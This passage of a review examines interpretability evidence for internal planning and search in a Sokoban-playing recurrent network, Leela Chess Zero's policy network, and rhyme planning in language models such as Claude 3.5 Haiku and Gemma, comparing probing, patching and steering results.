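Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and decoded the plan after each tick. Averaged over 1,000 levels, the F1 scores for both concepts rose over these ticks in all three layers. The scores measure how well the decoded plan matched what the agent later did, not how good the plan was. The decoded plan therefore moved toward its final form, as it would if a search were closing in on a choice or if the network's state were approaching an attractor.

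The researchers then looked at individual levels, most of which they had designed to make plans easy to see. In some levels, a chain of arrows grew forward from a box toward a target, while in others it grew backward from a target toward a box. Several chains could grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues concluded that the process resembles a parallel bidirectional search, which searches from the start and the goal at once until the two searches meet.

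The decoded plans also changed in ways that suggest evaluation. In one level, the first plan pushed a box down a short corridor to a target. This would have failed because the box would have blocked the player from reaching the side where the next push had to start. Within a few ticks, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the plan initially sent two boxes to the same target. One box could reach only that target, and the network redirected the other.

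Bush and colleagues describe such changes as the agent "realising" that a route is infeasible, but the probes recorded only that one set of arrows replaced another. The researchers give five examples of each pattern but do not count how often it occurs, and they call this part of their evidence qualitative.

A more systematic test uses corridors of different lengths. In these levels, the player starts next to a box that it can push straight onto a target at the mouth of a corridor, but this blocks the way to another box and target at the far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels with no extra thinking steps when the corridor had length 2, and needed one, two and three steps to do so for lengths 6, 10 and 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew back from the far end, and the plan for the first push changed once the path reached the entrance. Information about the far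 end therefore takes time to arrive. A backward search would produce this delay, but so would any process in which each square influences only its neighbours, including the spread of distance numbers through a maze.

### Forcing the longer route

Bush and colleagues changed the decoded plans to test whether they affect behaviour. For each concept, the probe learned one vector per direction and one for "never". Adding one of these vectors to the activations at a square pushes the network toward representing that value there.

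The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short route. In half of the levels the routes were for the player, and in the other half they were for a box. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short route at every step, and added a direction at the start of the long route until the player or the box had set off that way. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with vectors from random, untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

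| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random probes | 33.7% (±32.7) | 29.8% (±36.8) | 27.8% (±37.9) |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% (±13.9) | 30.9% (±25.8) | 4.1% (±5.4) |

*Averages over five probes, with standard deviations for the random ones, from Bush and colleagues. There were 200 levels of each type.*

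The trained vectors worked better in every layer, but the standard deviations for the random probes are so large that some random vectors must have diverted the agent in many levels. Part of the effect on the player's route may therefore come from disturbing the short route in almost any way. The clearest result is for box routes in the third layer, where trained vectors usually worked and random ones rarely did.

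Other interventions helped the agent instead of misleading it. The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent blocks a corridor and, without extra time, fails. When they added only an arrow representing the player stepping into the corridor, and did so in the second layer, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level, although the intervention included nothing about the box. One part of the plan had changed another part that conflicted with it. This is the nearest the study comes to causal evidence of evaluation, but it would also fit a settling network whose weights penalise conflicts, as the weights of Hopfield and Tank's network penalise two cities in the same position.

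Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on about 24,000 situations from difficult standard levels. They tried to change the direction of a single move and measured how often the agent moved accordingly. Interventions on box directions succeeded in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they counted success with any alternative direction that did not obviously ruin the level. Interventions on the player's direction succeeded in only 7.1%. The high success rates for the player's route in Bush and colleagues' levels may therefore depend on the simple design of those levels and on repeated changes to many squares.

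The interventions are strong evidence that plans for the boxes steer the agent, but they do not show how the network forms a plan. Overwriting a plan could change the agent's moves in the same way whether the plan came from a search, from network activity settling into a stable pattern, or from a stored rule.

### Plans and thinking time during training

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million moves during the first 50 million of its 250 million training moves. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more medium levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. Probe accuracy and the number of extra levels solved rose together, and the thinking steps helped reliably only once the probes could decode the plan well.

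That is what we would expect if the network used the extra time to improve its plan, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions. The correlation also weakened later in Taufeeque and colleagues' much longer training run. After about 200 million moves, the benefit of extra time on medium levels slowly declined, even as the agent kept getting better at the game. They speculate that the network had learned better heuristics for when to pace.

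### When the walls change

In a few other levels, Bush and colleagues changed the walls after the agent had formed a plan. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the decoded plan switched to another route in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the decoded plan switched to it in three examples and kept the longer route in two.

The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. Settling would explain this equally well. A new wall makes the old plan impossible, so the old state should no longer be stable and the network must move to another. Removing a wall leaves the old plan possible, and the state may still be in that plan's basin of attraction even though a better plan now exists. Jensen and colleagues' designed network behaved this way when it started close to the longer of two routes.

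A stored heuristic that looks only at the current board fits less well. It would produce the same plan for the new board regardless of what came before, so it could miss the shorter route only if it also missed it when that route was open from the start. Showing the network the final board from the beginning and comparing the plans would test this. Ten hand-picked examples are too few to settle the question.

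### A network without a loop

Bush and colleagues repeated the study on a ResNet, a network that passes the board through 24 blocks of layers, each with its own weights, and keeps no state between moves. Probes could decode both concepts from it. Their accuracy rose until about the tenth block for box pushes and about the sixteenth for the player's moves, as if the network first computed the boxes' routes and then the player's. In two of the four levels that the paper illustrates, the decoded plan solved the level by the tenth block. Interventions on the first block steered both the player and the boxes very successfully.

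Because the ResNet never repeats a step, it has no attractors in the strict sense. Yet its plans improve in stages and steer its behaviour, much like the DRC's, so these two properties cannot show that the DRC settles into an attractor. The ResNet's plans could come from a short search spread over its layers or from many stored rules applied in sequence.

The loop lets the DRC keep working on the same plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a different ResNet and found that its plans did not improve from one move to the next, because it had to compute each one from scratch. After equal training, the ResNet solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for the DRC.

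### Two readings of the same plans

Suppose the DRC's weights make neighbouring arrows reinforce each other when they form a possible route and suppress each other when they conflict. Suppose also that the board constantly activates arrows next to boxes and targets. Repeated updating would then extend chains of arrows from both ends and in many places at once. Longer corridors would take more ticks to fill. Chains that led two boxes to the same target would suppress each other, and a chain that ran into a wall would lose reinforcement. If researchers added an arrow, the rest of the plan would change to fit it. A settling account therefore predicts almost everything that Bush and colleagues present as signs of search.

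If the network settles in the strict sense, its state should also come to rest and recover from small disturbances. The evidence for this is mixed. After Taufeeque and colleagues stopped steering the agent towards a poor plan, it usually returned to a better one. In a level with two equally good routes, intervening on the first step alone fixed the agent's choice, as if it had pushed the state into one of two basins. But without the intervention, the agent took three steps to the right, turned back and went left. Similarly, when Bush and colleagues removed the player from levels, the network still formed plans to connect boxes with targets, but in some cases the plan later vanished although the board had not changed.

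The two groups draw different conclusions about search. Taufeeque and colleagues count a process as search only if it generates several full or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. They saw plans replace one another, but found no sign that the network represents several at once or compares their values. They also trained probes to predict the network's own estimate of its future reward. A probe with access to the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in that estimate, probably because it could count the squares the player was going to visit. Probes on single squares explained between 41% and 79%, and showed no pattern of separate values for separate plans. The researchers conclude, with low confidence, that the DRC does not perform this kind of search.

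This disagreement is partly about definitions. Bush and colleagues count the repair of a bad plan as evidence that the network evaluates plans, while Taufeeque and colleagues look for a comparison of values. A missing value signal does not rule out competition between routes, and neither does a map with one arrow per square. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found such competition in the network's weights, where stronger route segments inhibit conflicting weaker ones (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*).

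## Tracing future moves through a chess network

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero passes a chess position once through 15 layers and outputs a probability for every legal move. Unlike the Sokoban player, it has no loop, so any look-ahead has to happen within those 15 layers.

### Leela without its tree search

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is one of the strongest chess engines. It normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to suggest moves and judge the resulting positions. Researchers who study the network switch this search off, so any look-ahead they find must come from the network itself. The network still plays well without the search. A bot that used only a Leela policy network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

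Leela's training gives some reason to expect look-ahead. The network learned to reproduce the choices that tree search made with an earlier network, so it had to produce in one pass what the search had found by examining many positions. It could do this by looking ahead internally or by storing many rules that predict what a search would choose.

Leela is a transformer that keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for every pair of squares, that set how much information flows from one square to the other. The score of a move depends only on the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square).

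### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. To find positions where looking ahead would help, they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

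Jenner and colleagues discarded every puzzle that the full network failed to solve and every puzzle that a much smaller Leela network could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough for those. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the target square of the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Most of the effects they report are much weaker in the other 17%.

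The researchers also used the smaller network to prepare the patching experiments. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They looked for a change that made the full network abandon the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network's output. Such a change probably matters for a reason that shallow rules don't capture.

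### One puzzle, step by step

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6. Black must take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. The altered board differs at h6, which is on the file where the rook gives mate.

Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the original board and overwrote the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the knight move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In early layers, the largest effect came from h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In middle layers, it came from h4, where the rook will land two moves later, and in late layers, from g6, whose activations the network uses to score the knight move.

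The same sequence appeared on average across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

To find what carries the information from h4 to g6, the researchers patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. They then zeroed the single entry through which this head passes information from the third move's target to the first move's target, in this example from h4 to g6. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues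 describe the head as moving information "backward in time". Its role is fairly specialised, however, because the other 4,095 entries mattered more in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move.

The researchers also found 78 heads whose entries follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. A rook head, for example, connects h4 with squares a rook could reach from there. To stop the network from working out what the rook would do on h4, they would zero every rook-head entry that carries information out of h4, except the one to d4, where the rook starts. This leaves the move to h4 available but blocks its consequences.

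They measured this effect only on puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move, which excludes the three-move mate. In 60% of those puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or around a random square, had little effect. These piece-movement heads are the best candidate for a transition model in Leela, because they connect a piece's future square with what the piece could do there.

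**Decoding the third move.** Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's target from the first move's target. With h(y) for the activations at square y, the probe scores each possible square by

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(g6))

where U and V are learned matrices. This copies the way an attention head computes its entries. If the probe works on this puzzle, h4 gets the highest score, and a second probe of the same form then goes from h4 to d4, the square the rook comes from. After layer 12, the first probe found the correct target in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

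The random network is a weak control because it shows only that training put the information there. A stored rule that recognises a familiar mating pattern could mark both g6 and h4 without working through any moves. Such a rule explains the piece-movement experiment less easily, because recognising the whole pattern from the current board doesn't obviously require information about what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

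### Longer lines and alternative moves

Jenner and colleagues say that they tested look-ahead along a single line of play, and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search. They also found that the square of the opponent's reply had no unusual importance, although a search in a two-player game has to consider replies. They suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse.

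In a follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined both longer lines and alternative ones, and sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In the pattern 112, the first two moves share a square and the third lands elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. Patching showed that the fifth move's target also matters in most groups of five-move puzzles. The seventh move seems close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead, since a probe predicted its target only slightly better from Leela than from a random network.

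L12H12 carries information back from the fifth move as well as the third, and it responds to similar patterns of squares at different points in a line. This suggests a reusable mechanism instead of a separate rule for each depth. Cruz also decoded the opponent's replies with high accuracy, so the network represents them, even though patching their squares has little direct effect.

To test alternatives, Cruz needed positions with two good first moves. Of four million puzzles, 609 met the conditions, which included a probability of at least 30% for each move. Patching the target of one first move raised the odds of the other. Patching the third move's target in one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move too. L12H12 seemed to handle the two lines independently, with little information flowing between them. Each group had only 36 to 111 puzzles.

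These results suggest that Leela represents more than one line, but they are weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the other moves' probabilities. If two moves each have a probability of 50%, lowering one score by 1 changes the probabilities to 27% and 73%, even if the network computed the two scores separately. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

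Work on a later Leela network, BT4, suggests that it processes candidate moves separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated the network's layers with a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many of the features match recognisable chess facts, such as which squares an opposing rook defends. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they found the 100 features with the most influence on that move's probability. On average, only 7% of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both, and this fell to 1.6% when the network strongly favoured one move. Features also affected others in their own set more than those in the other set.

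One of their experiments does show the network using the opponent's possible response to score a move. In a position where White can checkmate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. The researchers then took the feature that marks squares defended by Black's rook and copied its activation on g7 to h7, as if the rook could recapture the queen. This lowered the mating move's probability to 9.3%.

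Leela may therefore evaluate several moves in parallel and compare them only at its output, where the move with the highest score is chosen. This could count as search under a broad definition if each score comes from following the move's consequences. Scoring moves and choosing among them at the output is not enough, because every policy network does that, including one that relies entirely on stored heuristics. The evidence that consequences determine the scores is good for the best line in selected puzzles but weak for the alternatives. No one has shown that one line suppresses another inside Leela, as competing routes do in the Sokoban network.

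### Solutions that appear and disappear

Look-ahead does not always determine the move that Leela plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) read out a full set of move probabilities after every layer, numbered 0 to 14, of the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. Their method, an extension of the "logit lens", sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes the result to the normal output stage. In a tournament between these readouts, ratings rose from 609 after layer 0 to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

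The correct move in a puzzle often ranked first at some middle layer and then dropped below another move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles, using selection rules close to those of Jenner and colleagues, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, but the network plays the quiet move queen to c8.

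| Readout | Queen takes f1 (correct) | Queen to c8 (played) |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 0 | 45.7% | under 0.1% |
| After layer 6 | 47.9% | under 0.1% |
| After layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% |
| After layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| After layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Full network | 5.8% | 37.0% |

*Probabilities from Sandmann and colleagues.*

The correct move already ranks first after layer 0, before L12H12 can contribute. It is a capture, and early layers tend to favour captures. A correct answer at a middle layer is therefore not enough to show that the network looked ahead, especially as 78% of the solutions to forgotten puzzles are captures.

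Sandmann and colleagues tested for look-ahead directly by running the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square was again unusually important in middle layers. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the example above, zeroing the one entry in L12H12 reduced the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

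They also estimated how often the midway solution depends on look-ahead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Zeroing the L12H12 entry removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the head's other entries. When they also zeroed the matching entry in a layer 13 head, the figure rose to 44.4%. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower bounds because the information can travel by other routes. The results show that look-ahead supports a substantial share of the lost solutions, while simpler heuristics may account for some of the rest.

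### A preference for safe moves

Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% require a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safety, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. They measured this with formulas from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, which score properties such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much a move drawn from its probabilities would change each property on average:

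Σ (probability of move m) × (score after m − score before m)

Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this preference causes the errors, the researchers used positions from ordinary games to calculate which direction in the activations strengthens it, then pushed the activations the other way. The best setting, which reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with this setting but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

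This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that the intervention only reveals a solution the network had already computed, because with the same setting the network also solved 34% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. The intervention may make the network more likely to play risky moves in general, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices.

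Leela also has a value head, a second output that estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move that the network chose. The researchers obtained these estimates by playing each move and running the network again on the new board, so the result does not show that the network had already found the answer from the original position. On the puzzle itself, the value head's average estimate of a win was 21.6%, compared with 75.6% after the correct move. In the example with the queen on f1, the estimate rose from 1.4% to 99.8%. The network can identify the winning position when given it as input, but its look-ahead from one move earlier does not reliably reach the same evaluation.

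A tree search gets around this by running the network on many future positions. When Sandmann and colleagues applied the search used in training to the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. The training objective would therefore have favoured the solution if these positions had come up in training. The last layer probably still favours cautious moves because they help in ordinary games, where the full network is much stronger than the readout after layer 13.

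### Look-ahead without demonstrated search

Leela never repeats a step, so it cannot settle in the strict sense. Its computation also fits poorly with the looser idea of a state gradually approaching its answer. Sandmann and colleagues found that in ordinary positions, the ranking of moves in early and middle layers had almost no correlation with the final ranking. The correlation rose sharply only in the last few layers, although the readouts were about equally confident throughout, which suggests that the layers were reordering the moves more than sharpening an existing preference.

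Stored heuristics explain part of Leela's play, including the early captures and probably the late caution. But in the selected puzzles, the experiments show that the network also represents a future move, uses what a piece could do after that move, and applies the result to its current choice. This look-ahead could be one component of a search. To demonstrate a full search, researchers would need to show that the network does the same for several lines of play and uses the results to choose between them.

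Even then, finding the algorithm would not be enough to predict the network's behaviour. In the forgotten puzzles, the mechanism that Jenner and colleagues discovered still works and favours the right move, but other parts of the network outweigh it. This also complicates oversight, because the network may have computed the right answer even when its output is wrong.

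## Planned words in language models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through its layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Although it produces only one token at a time, it could choose a word in advance, because attention heads can read the activations at earlier tokens at every later step. If the activations at the end of one line of a poem already represent the last word of the next line, every word in between can depend on it.

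Researchers often test for planning with rhyming couplets, where the second line must make sense and rhyme with the first. A model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the final word before starting the line and write the rest to fit it.

### "Rabbit" and "habit"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the company's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They initially expected the model to improvise its rhymes. To trace the computation, they approximated parts of the model with 30 million features, much as Lin and colleagues did for Leela, and mapped how those features influenced one another.

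The trace led back to the newline token between the two lines. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing both words and inserting a feature for "green", taken from another poem, affected the final word only when done at the newline.

The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features that typically precede comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the inserted word 70% of the time.

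This is good evidence that the model represents two candidates at once, and that one can take over when the other is suppressed. There is much less evidence that it evaluates them. Both words fit the rhyme, and "rabbit" also fits the carrot, but the experiments do not show that the model works out what kind of line each word would require. The insertions suggest that no later step checks the choice. After a first line ending in "light", inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but does not rhyme. A check for rhyme should have rejected "green", unless the insertion was strong enough to override it.

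Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They gained satisfying insight from their tracing method on about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes.

### Two conditions for latent planning

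Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that finding a future word in a model's activations is not enough to show planning. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has a predictable future but needs no plan. They define latent planning by what an internal representation of a future word or concept causes the model to do:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce that word or concept later than the next token.
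- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to write preceding text that suits the word.

After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and this may be why it later writes "Austin". But it would probably write "is" before the name of any capital, so this would not be backward planning, in which the planned word affects the words written before it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). In their simplest task, a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" follows it. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Zeroing such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five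 where a model had failed made it more likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze all other features, so features for the planned word act largely through intermediate features that favour "an".

A model could meet both conditions for latent planning without comparing any alternatives. One stored heuristic could map the job description to "accountant", and another could map "accountant" to "an". Latent planning is therefore a kind of look-ahead, and evidence of it is not enough to show search.

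Couplets gave weaker results. The 14-billion model found a correct rhyme about 60% of the time, but usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, its attention heads retrieved the sound to match from the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and strengthened those of a different rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words they generated before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. The exceptions were mostly short phrases, such as "in the night", where a feature for "night" was active slightly before the word appeared.

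### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method that works on many models. To push a model from rhymes in "-ing" to rhymes in "-ight", they computed

v = 1.5 × (average activation for "-ight" lines − average activation for "-ing" lines)

and added v to the activations of a single token at the end of the first line. They did this for 20 pairs of rhymes in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When they added it at the first line's last word, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. In one case, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

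The test for backward planning was to delete the first line and the last word of the second, then have the model supply a new last word. For example, a model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the words before "trick" had prepared for the rhyme, the new ending should rhyme with "brick" more often than chance, even though the model could no longer see that word. It did in every model, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably.

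These results look more favourable to backward planning than those of Hanna and Ameisen, though both studies included Qwen-3 models. The difference may come partly from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, which could supply the rhyme regardless of the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed it, which makes their test more sensitive to those words. But they deleted only one word of the second line, so they could not tell whether the preparation began at the start of the line or just before the end.

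In Gemma 2 9B, at least, the planned word's influence on word choice seems to come late in the line. In four couplets, two attention heads carried 59% to 93% of the steering effect. They attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually made a large difference to the next word only near the end of the second line.

Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions, for example from "an eye" to "a heart", and the article changed in the right direction in all 23 models. As with "an accountant", this shows that a later word affects an earlier one, but not that the model compared two answers.

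### Where the rhyme is stored

Steering at the last word of the first line gives ambiguous evidence of planning. Changing the activations at "brick" to resemble those at "pain" is much like changing the word itself, so it would alter the rhyme even in a model that improvises. The newline is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must come from earlier tokens.

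In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word a model would write, using 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline did much better than probes at the words that followed. In Gemma 3, the gap between the newline and the first word of the second line grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

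They then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. For example, they took a first line ending in "fright", replaced the activations at one position with those from the same line ending in "fear", and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the couplet ended with "and hoped that someone would appear".

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
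|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

*Results from Ma and Rui with all layers patched at once, from 100 samples per entry.*

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the newline. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word controlled the rhyme in that model's early layers. Around layer 30 of 62, in what they call a handoff, the last word's influence dropped sharply and the newline's rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33.

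They traced the handoff to five attention heads, three in layer 28 and two in layer 30. They changed only the last word's activations, recorded what these heads then wrote to the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the newline in the best single layer. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect. The experiments used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

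The five heads move information about the rhyme to the newline. This information may include only the sound that the line must end with, because the patching test counts any word with the new rhyme as a success. That would constrain the answer without yet choosing a particular word. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, stood for particular words.

Size alone doesn't explain which models use the newline. Llama 3.1 70B doesn't, but Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect in the much smaller Gemma 2 9B and in Gemma 3 27B.

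In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no plan at the newline in still smaller models. Inserting a word's feature there before Gemma 2 2B composed a line made that word the first in the line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not determine the rhyme. Another experiment used pairs of poems that differed only in the word to rhyme with. Swapping all of the newline's activations between them produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. Jacopin considers it possible that these models improvise, but does not claim to have shown it.

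### Why probes and patches disagree

Probing and patching give different results when the model stores information in a place that later steps do not use. In most of Ma and Rui's models, attention probably copies information about the rhyme to the newline, but the model reads it directly from the end of the first line when producing later words. Jacopin similarly found that the newline's activations differed between the paired poems, yet swapping them hardly affected the rhyme.

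Hanna and Ameisen found a larger gap in a story-writing task. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second one introducing an animal. Probes on Llama 3 8B predicted the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The probe may be detecting only the story's setting. If the first sentence mentions a pond, a duck becomes more likely, whether or not the model has chosen one. Decoding is therefore useful for finding where a plan might be, but it is weak evidence that the model uses one.

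A failed patch could instead mean that the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere. But in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the last word changed the rhyme even in late layers, when the newline should already have held the original one. The unpatched copy at the newline was therefore probably not serving as a backup.

### A newer and larger model

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) repeated the rabbit experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Haiku. They trained one copy of the model to describe the model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. At the newline, the description mentioned "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers changed these to "mouse" and "house", and "carrots" to "cheese", then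 converted the old and new descriptions back into activations and added the difference at the newline.

When the intervention was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. It worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so here too the model produced an ending that a check for rhyme should have rejected. The descriptions can also include invented details, so the appearance of "habit" does not prove that the model was considering it. The edit's success is stronger evidence, but it comes from a single couplet.

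All the results in this section come from small or older models, and none come from the strongest models of late 2026. Model families differ in irregular ways, so it is hard to predict what the strongest models do.

### A pull toward a likely ending

The evidence also fits a simpler account than search. The first line activates a sound and a topic, which together activate "rabbit". That activation then raises the probability of later words that often come before "rabbit". Stored associations could produce all of this. "Habit" would also be active because it matches the sound, and the model would usually use the more strongly activated word. This only loosely resembles settling into an attractor, because an ordinary language model, unlike a looped one, does not repeatedly update the activations at the newline.

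A model can also write toward an ending set by the prompt. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which the prompt specifies a sentence's length and last word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". When the requested length was below 11 words, almost all of the model's sentences had exactly that length. To do this, the model has to coordinate the ending and the words before it to some degree, but it doesn't have to compare possible endings.

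Some evidence that models represent several continuations comes from outside poetry. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed the activations of language models into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes for different parts of the computation shared. In several tasks, including path-finding, the codes from before the answer contained information about correct continuations that the model did not produce. This is a correlation across many examples, and it does not show that the model evaluates these alternatives or uses them to choose.

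Even those traces are hard to interpret. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, notes that a probe that can identify the chosen option may find the unchosen one by elimination. To prevent this, Sion built pairs of artificial worlds in which the model made the same choice from the same options, but which differed in which unchosen option could continue. A probe relying only on the choice and on unchanged representations of the options would be right at most half the time. Sion's probe scored 52.1%, consistent with chance. A different probe might still find the alternatives, so Sion does not take this result as evidence that they were absent.

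Evidence that language models evaluate candidate rhymes is missing. A convincing example would be a couplet in which the most strongly activated rhyme would lead to a bad line, and the model drops it for that reason before writing the line's first word.

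## Reading the weights of the Sokoban player

Probes showed that the DRC holds a plan, but not how it builds one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process through the weights of the same DRC they had probed earlier.

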